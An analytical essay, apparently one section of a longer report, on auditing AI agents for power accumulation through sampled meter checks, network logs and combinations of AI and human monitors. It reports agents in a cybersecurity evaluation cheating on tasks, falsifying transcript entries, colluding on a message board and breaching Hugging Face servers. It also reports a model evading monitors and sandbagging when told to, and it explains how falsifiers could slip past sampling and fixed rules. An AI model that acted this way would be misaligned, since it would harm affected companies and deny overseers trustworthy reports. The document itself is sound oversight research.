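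### How nuclear inspectors check a suspect's figures

Nuclear inspectors have long depended on figures from the countries they inspect. A country with a civil nuclear programme keeps its own accounts of uranium and plutonium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has to find out whether any of it is going into weapons. Nuclear Engineering International says the agency must verify that a state's statements are correct and complete. The agency's basic method is accountancy. Containment and surveillance, largely seals and cameras, support the accounts much as cryptographic fingerprints support a log.

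The central quantity is *material unaccounted for*, which the European Nuclear Society defines as the difference between the real inventory and the stock in the account books. A plant that starts the year with 500 kilograms, receives 200 and ships 180 should have 520 left. If a stocktake finds 517, 3 kilograms are unaccounted for. This does not necessarily mean theft. Material sticks to pipes and ends up in waste, and no instrument is exact, so every large plant has some discrepancy.

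A thief can hide within this normal error by taking small amounts over a long period, which is called protracted diversion. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which somebody might make a bomb. If 8 kilograms disappeared overnight, the next stocktake would probably show it. But a thief who took 700 grams a month would have 8.4 kilograms after a year, and at a plant whose monthly figure is typically off by 2 kilograms, no single month would look unusual. Bigger plants are harder to protect, because an error of 1 per cent at a plant that processes 8,000 kilograms a year is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. *Strengthening Nuclear Security System Against Insider Theft of Nuclear Material* (Kikuchi, 2017) concludes that accounting systems need a quantitative and timely way to detect protracted theft by insiders.

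Adding up the monthly discrepancies helps catch a thief who cannot change the accounts, but not an operator who steals, because the operator supplies the figures. A plant that has lost 3 kilograms can declare a closing stock of 520 kilograms and report that nothing is missing.

Inspectors deal with this by measuring some of the material themselves. The operator first declares a value for every container. The inspectors then choose containers at random, measure them and compare the results with the declarations. Suppose the declared 520 kilograms are in 400 similar containers, and the 40 that the inspectors choose hold a total of 0.3 kilograms less than declared. The sample is a tenth of the containers, so the inspectors estimate that the whole stock is 3 kilograms short and compare this with the operator's claim that nothing is missing. The operator has to declare the values first, because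 an operator who knew which containers the inspectors would choose could make the declarations for those 40 accurate.

### Re-metering a sample of machines

An AI company could check compute in the same way, except that nobody can measure an hour of computing after it has passed, whereas plutonium is still in its container when the inspector arrives. The company would therefore need an independent meter on every machine, but it could save effort by reading only a random sample. Someone the agents cannot influence should choose the sample, and only after the declared figures are final.

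Suppose the company has 1,000 machines, and an AI prepares a record of how many hours each one worked during a month. Staff read the meters on 50 of them and find that those 50 worked a total of 30 hours more than recorded. That is an average of 0.6 hours per machine, so the estimated shortfall in the record for all 1,000 is 600 hours.

How far to trust the 600 depends on how the 30 hours are spread. For *n* machines out of *N*, the standard error of the estimate (its typical error from the luck of the draw) is

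*N* × (*s* / √*n*) × √(1 − *n*/*N*)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences between meter and record. If the differences are similar from machine to machine, with a standard deviation of one hour, the standard error is about 138 hours, and the true shortfall probably lies between 325 and 875. If a single machine accounts for all 30 hours and the other 49 match the record exactly, the standard error rises to about 585 hours. The estimate of 600 is then nearly useless, but staff know exactly which machine to examine.

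Sometimes people only want to know whether any records in a set have been falsified. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and a check always recognises a false one, a random sample of *n* records finds at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A sample of 30 has a 79 per cent chance of finding one if 5 per cent of the records are false, but only a 26 per cent chance if 1 per cent are. To reach a 95 per cent chance, people would need to check about 300 records if 1 per cent are false, and about 3,000 if one in a thousand is. If the check recognises only half of the false records, a sample of 30 has a 53 per cent chance, rather than 79, of finding one when 5 per cent are false.

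These sample sizes hardly depend on how many records exist, so 300 checks work about as well on ten million records as on ten thousand. People can therefore use sampling even when the full record is far too large to read, but sampling finds widespread falsification much more easily than rare falsification. Anthropic reviewed part of its internal traffic only by sampling 0.2 per cent of it, which gave any particular transcript a 1-in-500 chance of review. Diario TI reports that this part of the traffic included the incidents from Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations.

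An accumulating AI could respond by falsifying very few records, each by a large amount. Inspectors meet the same tactic with two kinds of instrument: a quick check on many items to find large discrepancies, and a precise measurement of a few to find small ones. Suppose a rough power reading on every machine would reveal any error above 24 hours a month. To hide 600 hours, the AI would then have to falsify the figures for at least 25 machines. The sample size that has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them is approximately

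1,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/25)) ≈ 113

The AI could spread the 600 hours over all 1,000 machines instead. Any sample would then include falsified figures, but the meters would have to be accurate enough to reveal an error of 36 minutes in a month.

Compute is easier to measure than plutonium because a counter can record hours of use almost exactly. But the counter doesn't record whether each hour went to an approved project, so that remains uncertain. Accountancy also works only for resources that can be tallied and balanced, such as compute, electricity and money. It doesn't work for influence over people, which can't be inventoried, or for passwords, because an agent that copies a password leaves the original in place and a stocktake would find nothing missing.

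The sample also covers only what is on the list. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, noted that crises in Iraq, North Korea and Iran had drawn attention to undeclared facilities, which the International Atomic Energy Agency was poorly equipped to find. He maintained, however, that verifying declared material was still the foundation of safeguards. For an AI company, an undeclared facility might be a cloud account that nobody put on the list. Staff should build the list of machines from purchase and payment records, and sometimes start with a physical machine or an invoice and check that the list includes it.

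### Network logs or AI monitors

Simon Willison, a technology blogger, would rely much less on AI to watch AI. According to Cadena 3, he argues that a misbehaving agent that suspects another AI is watching may try to deceive it, which turns oversight into a contest between the two. He pointed out that OpenAI's models had already conspired to fool an AI evaluator. He would prefer detailed records of what an agent does, which people can process with ordinary tools. Inc. Russia specifies that he means logs of network activity. In his view, much of what went wrong at the AI companies was poor basic security, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had watched its agents' network traffic closely enough.

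This argument is strong for totals. A short program can count the outside addresses that a group of agents has contacted, or add up the data they sent to each. It gives the same answer every time. It has no goals to share with the agents, and they cannot persuade it to be lenient. Avery Pennarun, who heads the networking company Tailscale, told the same reporters that little of this is new to security specialists.

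The usual reply is that such logs show traffic but not purpose. An agent that downloads a library from an approved site may produce entries similar to those of an agent that uses the site to leave messages for other agents. Origin argues that Hugging Face had logs from many of its systems during the attack, but none held the whole chain from an agent's intention to its result. Origin has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a product that reconstructs such chains, but Pennarun has described a similar gap himself. He writes in TechRadar's *Tame your AI gremlins before the chaos becomes permanent* that companies often discover during an incident that their logs can identify "the bot" but not who set it to work or what limits should have applied.

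Another objection is the volume of records. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, said in remarks quoted by Sloan that there was too much data to understand what was happening without heavy use of AI. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the investigators spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis and had to ask OpenAI to raise their processing limit from 40 million tokens (word fragments) a minute to 400 million. Just keeping all the records can be too expensive. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank that logs every step its agents take with new clients. Srikumar and Nguyen consider the cost of storing and processing all this impractical, and much of the data would belong to other companies anyway.

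The objection about size is weaker for network logs, because a log is a table and ordinary software can add up billions of rows. Greenblatt's team was reading transcripts, which are long passages of prose that ordinary software cannot interpret. With a log, AI becomes hard to avoid only when somebody has to explain why a total rose. An aggregate check can therefore follow Willison and compute the total with ordinary software, then use AI to explain any rise. An unreliable AI could not hide the rise, because it would not be computing the total.

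OpenAI has moved some way towards this. Diario TI reports that on 29 October 2026 OpenAI described a monitoring system that compares its AI reviewers' findings with network logs, though only for sensitive workloads. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* agrees with security specialists that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But it argues that thirty-year-old security methods are not enough, because agents are becoming more capable and controlling them is still an unsolved problem.

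### When agents write the standard

The ordinary tools that Willison prefers are also software, and agents now write most of the software at some AI companies. A log that no agent can alter has limited use if agents wrote the rules that classify its entries as normal or abnormal.

That can happen without any tampering, through what Carlucci and colleagues call codebase saturation, in which the code, tests and documents that agents have already written become the standard for later work.

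Suppose people at a company have written 10,000 automated tests, and the company now adds 500 a month, of which agents write 90 per cent. Agents will have written about a third of all the tests after one year and about half after two. They would reach these shares sooner if they also revised the old tests.

The effect on an aggregate check could be large. Suppose a company cancels the credentials for its test jobs after one day. An agent working on a slow job writes in the documentation that such credentials normally last 30 days. Other agents follow the documentation, one of them writes a test that expects 30 days, and the monitor begins to treat a month-old credential as routine. With the same number of jobs, the company could end up with thirty times as many live credentials, all correctly listed in the log. Code review is unlikely to catch the change because, as Carlucci and colleagues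 observe, reviewers assess individual changes, not the overall position those changes produce.

Codebase saturation is another pattern that Carlucci and colleagues could not confirm at a real company. Their method also assumes that everyone involved is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately tries to shift the standard. Such an agent could presumably shift it faster.

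A company can keep a dated copy of the tests, access rules and documentation that people wrote or carefully checked, in storage that agents cannot write to. Staff would regularly test the current code and permissions against both that copy and the current standard. Anything that passes the current standard but fails the old one deserves attention. In the example, the old rule would flag every credential more than a day old.

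Many of these failures will be harmless, because software and working practices change for good reasons. But replacing the whole protected copy to clear them would have the same effect as resetting a baseline after every alarm. A person should instead approve each change separately and keep the earlier wording beside it.

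## Choosing monitors that do not all fail together

Protected records and totals computed by ordinary software still leave a lot to judgement. When a total rises, a monitor has to read the transcripts and decide whether the extra work belonged to an approved project. A company can give this job to another copy of the model it is watching, a different model from the same developer, a rival developer's model, an older and weaker model, a set of fixed rules, or people. The monitor needs to understand the activity well enough to recognise a violation, but candidates that understand it well tend to lack independence. Independence matters because whatever makes the agents misbehave, or makes another monitor miss the misbehaviour, could otherwise make this monitor fail too.

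| Monitor | Understanding of the activity | Mistakes in common with the accumulating AI | Chance of shared goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the same model | As good as the agent's own | Nearly all | Highest |
| Different model, same developer | Usually close to the agent's | Many | High, because much of the training is the same |
| Rival developer's model | Usually close to the agent's | Almost as many | Lower |
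| Older, weaker model | Poor on complex work | Few, but it makes many others | Lower, especially if another developer made it |
| Fixed rules | Only what somebody wrote down | None, unless agents write the rules | None |
| People | Good on purpose, poor on volume | Fewer | None, though AI systems may influence them |

The last column is a judgement, because nobody has measured how often AI systems share goals. There is much better evidence about shared mistakes.

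### What a second monitor adds

Suppose two monitors each miss 10 per cent of violations, and a case goes to a person if either monitor flags it. The company then misses only the violations that both monitors miss. If the misses are independent, that is 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or 1 per cent. If both monitors always miss the same violations, it is 10 per cent and the second monitor is useless. In between, the answer depends on the correlation ρ between the misses, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. For two monitors with the same miss rate *p*,

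joint miss rate = *p*² + ρ × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If two monitors each fail on 10 per cent of cases and their failures have a correlation of 0.5, both fail on 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5 per cent, of cases. The company therefore gets half the improvement it would expect from adding an independent monitor.

With three or more monitors, the correlation between each pair does not determine how often all of them miss the same violation. If three monitors each miss 10 per cent of violations and each pair jointly misses 5.5 per cent, all three together could miss as little as 1 per cent or as much as 5.5 per cent. At 5.5 per cent, the third monitor catches no violation that the other two both miss.

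Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved the general point and then measured how much it matters by testing 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems that every model attempted, or 5.2 per cent, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3 per cent. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. Chen attributes the excess to a component common to all the models, which makes them all fail on some of the same problems. A company should therefore take violations that people have confirmed and count directly how many every monitor missed.

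The rule for combining reports also matters. Suppose three independent monitors each miss 10 per cent of harmful transcripts and wrongly flag 2 per cent of harmless ones. If any one monitor can raise an alarm, the system misses 0.1 per cent of harmful transcripts and produces about 5,900 false alarms per 100,000 harmless ones. If an alarm needs two votes out of three, it misses 2.8 per cent and produces about 120 false alarms. Most research on panels of AI models uses majority votes, so its accuracy figures are little help in judging a system in which one monitor can raise an alarm.

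### How far models' mistakes overlap

Models make the same mistakes much more often than chance would predict. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random guesses. A larger set of 349 models showed the same pattern. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. Accurate models also tended to share their remaining errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Choosing monitors from different companies therefore does little to guarantee that they will make different mistakes. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87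 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Similarity between models affects how they judge each other. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had 9 models mark the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. They measured the similarity of each pair on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, using a score that removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a large Llama model 67 per cent, although the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent on the multiple-choice test and the Llama model 51 per cent. Because the more accurate models deserved some of their higher marks, the researchers controlled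 for accuracy, and similarity still correlated with marks for all nine judges, at between 0.35 and 0.65.

They also sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. Mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose, and question difficulty explained little of this. The study covers only multiple-choice questions and cannot show what causes the similarity, but the trend gives some reason to doubt that better monitors will also be more independent.

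More recent models fit the trend. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 cases with known answers. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they went wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

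*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

So three judges from three companies provided only as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine somewhat older models from seven families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes when judging whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. Asking them to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike.

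Choosing monitors from different developers makes their mistakes only slightly less correlated. It did not help in Hossain and colleagues' tests, where the average error correlation was 0.42 for frontier models from different developers and 0.40 for three Gemini models. On one set of questions, Chen measured 0.53 within model families and 0.46 between them. If two monitors each miss 10 per cent of cases, that difference lowers the share both miss from 5.8 to 5.1 per cent.

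Some evidence conflicts with this. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini, the two best models on its 62 tasks, and an average correlation of 0.90 among the weaker models' errors. Kohli had found Claude and Gemini to be the most alike of all his pairs, at 0.60. The two studies used different model versions and different tasks, and 62 tasks is not many, so neither figure shows how alike two models are in general. A company will have to test its monitors on agents' transcripts to find out whether they fail together there.

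### When a copy reviews a copy

A second copy of the watched model is better suited to interpreting the agent's work than any other candidate, because it has the same knowledge of programming tools and is likely to follow the agent's shorthand. But it also makes almost all the same errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.91 between separate answers from one small model to estimation questions, against 0.59 between answers from different models. If misses were as strongly correlated as the single model's errors, adding a second copy would cut a 10 per cent miss rate only to 9.2 per cent.

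A copy of the model may also be a lenient monitor. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models on code and on actions such as sending emails. The models reviewed the same work either in a fresh conversation, as a user's submission, or in the conversation where they had just produced it. They rated it safer and more correct in the original conversation, and the bias was largest for bad work. In one coding test, the chance that a model rated a random working patch above a random faulty one fell from 99 per cent in a fresh conversation to 89 per cent in the original one. In another, models were five times as likely in the original conversation to approve a patch that had followed a malicious instruction hidden in the code. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 after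 leaking them itself.

The model's leniency depended on where the patch appeared in the conversation, and telling the model that it had written the patch had hardly any effect. An investigator who changed only the stated author would therefore have missed this bias. An investigator who tested the monitor on other models' work would also have missed it, because the effect was much weaker there. A company that relied on such a test would set its alarm threshold wrongly. Giving the models more room to reason did not reliably reduce the bias.

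Starting a fresh conversation that contains only the transcript and the question largely avoids the problem and takes little extra computing. Companies may still be tempted to ask the agent itself, since continuing an existing conversation takes even less. Khullar and colleagues do not present the bias as evidence of scheming, and they consider these models very unlikely to be explicit schemers. Their result shows that a monitor can protect an agent's misconduct unintentionally. Investigators who find a monitor judging a copy of itself leniently should rule out this bias before they suspect scheming.

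### Weaker models, fixed rules and people

An older or smaller model makes more mistakes, but they are different ones. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between frontier models and small open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). The small ones chose the better response just 66 per cent of the time, where guessing would achieve 50. Even so, such a monitor can be worth having. For two monitors with different miss rates *p* and *q*,

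joint miss rate = *p* × *q* + ρ × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

If a strong monitor misses 10 per cent of violations and a weak one misses 34 per cent, and their misses have a correlation of 0.07, both miss the same violation 4.4 per cent of the time. Replacing the weak monitor with a second strong one from another developer, with a 10 per cent miss rate and a correlation of 0.42, would raise that figure to 4.8 per cent. The weak monitor is therefore a slightly better addition, even though it misses more than three times as many violations on its own.

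The difficulty is false alarms. If the weak model also misjudged 34 per cent of harmless transcripts, it would send people 34,000 of every 100,000. A company could have the strong monitor review those flags first, but it would dismiss the violations it had already failed to recognise, so the weak monitor would add nothing. Weak models are better suited to narrow questions that they can answer reliably, such as whether an agent tried again after a refusal. They also struggle to judge work beyond their own ability. Kim and colleagues noticed that a judge underrates any model more accurate than itself, because it cannot recognise correct answers to questions it would have got wrong.

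Like the short programs that add up network logs, fixed rules have no goals they could share with the agents they monitor, and they take almost no compute to run. But a rule that flags every credential without a current task cannot determine what the credential is for, so an agent that knows the rule can keep a pretext task open to avoid being flagged. The rules will also miss any form of accumulation that their writers did not anticipate.

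People are probably more independent of AI models than AI models are of each other. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Kohli estimated that ten human answers to his questions were worth four to six independent votes. His comparison somewhat favors people, since the majority of human answers also defined the correct answer, and he had to assume that individual annotators were interchangeable.

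Human monitors can read only a small share of transcripts, and they increasingly struggle to understand them, since people who stop doing the work themselves may lose the skill to judge it. At the rate Pistillo and colleagues reported for Anthropic, a flagged transcript has a 1-in-2,000 chance of being read by a person. If people choose transcripts at random, an AI accumulating power would have to leave about 700 flagged transcripts before there was a 30 per cent chance that someone had read even one. The reader would then have to recognise the power accumulation. To catch it at a useful rate, human checks will have to rely mainly on something other than reading transcripts, such as comparing the total with a supplier's bill.

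### A cause that disables every AI monitor

So far the monitors have failed case by case, so adding another monitor helped as long as it caught something all the others had missed. But a single fact, called a common cause, can make all of them fail at once. A mundane example is a logging system that drops a tenth of the traffic. Every monitor that reads those logs misses that tenth, no matter who built the monitor. The most serious common cause would be a goal that all the AI monitors share with the AI that is accumulating power.

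Let *c* be the chance that all the AI monitors share the accumulator's goals, in which case they report nothing. Let *j* be the rate at which they all miss a violation otherwise, and *h* the proportion that an independent human check catches. The overall miss rate is

(*c* + (1 − *c*) × *j*) × (1 − *h*)

If *c* is 5 per cent, *j* is 1 per cent (two independent monitors that each miss 10 per cent) and *h* is 30 per cent, the overall miss rate is (0.05 + 0.0095) × 0.7, or about 4.2 per cent. A third independent AI monitor that misses 10 per cent reduces *j* to 0.1 per cent, but the overall miss rate falls only to 3.6 per cent. Adding more AI monitors could not bring it below 3.5 per cent. With only the original two AI monitors, doubling the human catch rate to 60 per cent lowers the overall miss rate to 2.4 per cent.

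All these inputs are assumptions. Nobody knows the chance of shared goals, and the 30 per cent figure may make the human check look better than it is. The table shows the overall miss rate for other values.

| Chance that all AI monitors share the accumulator's goals | Two AI monitors and the human check | With a third AI monitor | With the human catch rate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7% | 0.07% | 0.4% |
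| 1% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 4.2% | 3.6% | 2.4% |
| 5%, and the two monitors' misses correlate at 0.5 | 7.2% | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| 20% | 14.6% | 14.1% | 8.3% |

The money is better spent on people than on the third monitor, unless one puts the chance of shared goals below about 1 per cent. When the first two monitors often fail together, as in the row with correlated misses, a truly independent third one is worth about as much as the better human check, but the studies of shared mistakes suggest that such a monitor would be hard to find among frontier models. The third monitor achieves more than the better human check when people catch very few violations, for example when the improvement is only from 5 to 10 per cent.

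The human check must also stay independent of the AI monitors. If people see only what the monitors forward, they cannot catch anything that all the monitors miss, and the overall miss rate in the main example rises from 4.2 to about 6 per cent.

The calculation also supports using a rival's model as one of the two AI monitors because, apart from making different mistakes, it may not share the goals of the developer's own models. Suppose that in four-fifths of the cases where goals are shared, only the developer's own models share them, perhaps because something in that developer's training went wrong. The rival's model still works in those cases and misses only its usual 10 per cent. The overall miss rate becomes (0.01 + 0.04 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.01) × 0.7, or about 1.6 per cent, which is better than doubling the human catch rate would achieve. The four-fifths is a guess, but the benefit is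 large over a wide range of values. A company that does not want a competitor's service to read its confidential transcripts could run another developer's open-weight model on its own machines, though it would have to accept some loss of ability.

### Whether shared mistakes mean shared goals

We cannot estimate the chance that models share goals from studies of the mistakes they share, because models that think alike may still want different things. Two students who learned from the same faulty textbook will give the same wrong answers in an exam, but they may still be competing for a single scholarship.

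Comparing monitors' errors can also fail to detect a disloyal monitor. A monitor that shared the accumulator's goals would have good reason to do its ordinary work accurately and leave out only the findings that mattered, so it could look independent in a study of judging errors. Low correlation on test questions is therefore evidence against shared blind spots but hardly any evidence of loyalty.

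A better argument for shared goals is that all copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that largely determine what the model does. If training gave the model a lasting aim, such as freeing AI systems from human control, every copy would have that aim. A monitoring copy would then know to side with a copy that was accumulating power, without needing a message from it. Different models from one developer might also share an aim, since they have much of their training in common.

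The strength of this argument depends on whether the aim refers to the agent that holds it. Suppose each copy wants to succeed at whatever task it has. An agent then wants more compute for its project, while a copy assigned to find violations wants to catch it, so their aims conflict even though they share a disposition. METR found that agents deceived people mainly to finish a task or to appear to have finished it, which fits this kind of aim better than a cause shared by AI systems. Agents also don't always go along with each other. One declined to join the Hugging Face attack, and one subagent objected to silencing alerts, though such cases don't show that unanimity is rare.

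Whether a copy regards another copy as itself also seems to depend on what it has been told. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that gave models different accounts of what they were. Some accounts identified the model with a single running instance, and others with something that can exist in many places at once, such as its parameters or its lineage. Models given the second kind of account treated any one instance as dispensable and favoured having more instances, even though nobody had instructed them to spread. In one set of tests, their approval was 20 to 27 percentage points higher for an identical deployment than for an unrelated one.

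A different description changed how the same model treated its copies, which weakens the claim that identical weights must produce solidarity. Developers can avoid telling a monitor that it and the agents are parts of one self, and they can give it a separate task and a fresh conversation. These measures might not work if training has given the model a strong aim, and nobody can yet check for one reliably. It is reasonable to treat copies as the most likely to share goals, models from the same developer as somewhat less likely and rivals' models as less likely still, though the actual probabilities are unknown.

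### Why use AI monitors at all

AI monitors can review far more material than people can. Suppose a violation appears in a single transcript. A monitor that reads every transcript and misses half of all violations has a 50 per cent chance of catching it, or 47.5 per cent after allowing for a 5 per cent chance that the monitor is disloyal. A perfectly accurate human reviewer who reads a random 0.2 per cent of transcripts has a 0.2 per cent chance. The AI monitor remains more likely to catch the violation at any plausible level of distrust. A monitor that may be disloyal does harm mainly when people treat a lack of alerts as proof that nothing is wrong and give up other checks.

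AI monitors are also more consistent than people. They can apply the same written boundary to the first transcript and the millionth, and a company can rerun them on last year's records with a new question. If a monitor has a blind spot, consistency means it will leave the same kind of case out of the total every time. But a repeatable error is easier to find and measure than one that varies with how tired a reviewer is.

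According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company monitors all external use of the model that involves tools, using a system similar to its internal one. This takes a significant amount of computing. OpenAI regards the model's own alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer.

The same document reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text.

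In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned, and its other evaluations support that. But a model that reveals less in its reasoning could also receive fewer flags without behaving any better. Anyone comparing the two models should therefore also count the agents' actions, such as which credentials they used and which machines they reached, using records that do not depend on the agents' reasoning.

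## Checking what AI analysts report

People who rely on an AI analyst see its report and perhaps a few of the records behind it. They need to know whether the report is right, but have far too little time to repeat the analysis. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, give an unusually frank account of this problem. They spent six days at OpenAI investigating its agents' attack on Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of their analysis, and about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on that model. The others ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

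### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit particular flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be exploited through the specified flaw, so many of the agents had an impossible task. Some of them looked for ways to cheat, noticed other agents running alongside them, and set up a message board on an internal service. Between 8 and 13 July about 1,200 agents used the board to send each other more than 70,000 messages and files.

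Within hours the agents had worked out how to get the answers to their tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained an answer improperly, though OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Much of the work on the board went into fooling this imagined scorer, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

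OpenAI had an early chance to stop this. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were already using an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. A second alert, on 5 July, led staff to discover that agents had gained administrator control of the service hosting the board. OpenAI took the service offline and blocked the routes the agents had used, but it resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. It next detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs the company missed or did not act on.

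A person who read one agent's transcript could have seen that the agent was cheating and exchanging notes with others. Investigators saw the size of the campaign and how the agents divided the work only when they combined the records. One coordinating agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents who took them on often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that began with this coordinator. With only 285 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues could not tell how sophisticated the coordination was. They could piece together the large projects only after OpenAI gave them a nearly complete set.

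### A thousand pages of analysis

The final set contained about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and a copy of the message board with 1.2 million entries, most of which were fragments of files. The investigators ran twelve searches over all the transcripts. In each search, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a single kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents, and rated every example from 1 to 5 for importance. An analyst, also based on GPT-5.6 Sol, then read the highest-rated examples and a random selection of the others and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators mostly read the passages the analysts picked out.

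The AI analysts used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The three investigators had six days, so reading it all would have meant more than 55 pages each per day, on top of interviewing staff, requesting data and planning the next search. They did not have time to read much of what some of the searches produced. They tried to check samples by hand, but a message or a line of reasoning often made no sense without the long passage around it. The analysts' reports were also hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators concluded that they had been forced to defer substantially to the analysts.

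More time would have helped. OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit, and each of the two later visits changed the report considerably. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that a full investigation, including of the causes in training, could take weeks or months. But Wijk and colleagues did not think they could have managed without AI analysts in the time they had.

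### Falsified entries that the search missed

The first search for deception missed all the falsified entries in the transcripts. The investigators came across some while following up its results, and added a search for tampering. This search found 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, in which an agent had successfully falsified at least one entry. The investigators then found several cases it had missed, including falsification by the agent that had founded the message board. They attribute most of the misses to GPT-5.6 Sol's trouble following complex tampering, and some perhaps to gaps in the transcripts. They expect the true share to be somewhat above 7 per cent.

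The falsification probably did little damage to this investigation. Every case the investigators found was a small experiment and was obvious once someone looked at it. The agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, and the investigators saw no agent use falsified entries to hide a larger plan. They note that they cannot rule out subtle falsification, because it would be designed to be hard to find.

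The first search is the more worrying failure. An analyst who reported "no falsified entries" after that search would have summarized its results honestly and still been wrong, because the question was too general. In an aggregate check, an analyst should therefore search separately for each kind of gain, such as new credentials or leftover processes, instead of searching for "signs of power accumulation".

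### Errors, sympathy and lies

Wijk and colleagues report many simple errors by AI analysts. One analyst left out a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting people to the attack returned ten examples, of which three to six were real. The investigators believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. Better instructions reduced them somewhat.

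The evidence of bias is thinner and consists mainly of the investigators' impressions. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and labelled the change as something harmless. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive, and the investigators considered it substantially misleading. When they asked another analyst to review the episode, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change and the agent might have thought the repository's owner had too.

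An analyst that adopts the agent's point of view will tend to excuse the agent, but it can also make the agent look more impressive than it was. Wijk and colleagues worry about both effects. It is also unclear whether GPT-5.6 Sol favoured the agent for being an AI, since it might be equally charitable when summarising a human's own account of a crime.

The investigators did not notice any analyst deliberately lying, but they are not confident that they would have. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated in the attack while knowing that it was not allowed, and the investigators suggest that reading about this could have made the analysts more likely to think of colluding. Their report therefore shows that the analysts were unreliable and gives some evidence that they were too charitable, but it does not settle whether any of them was disloyal.

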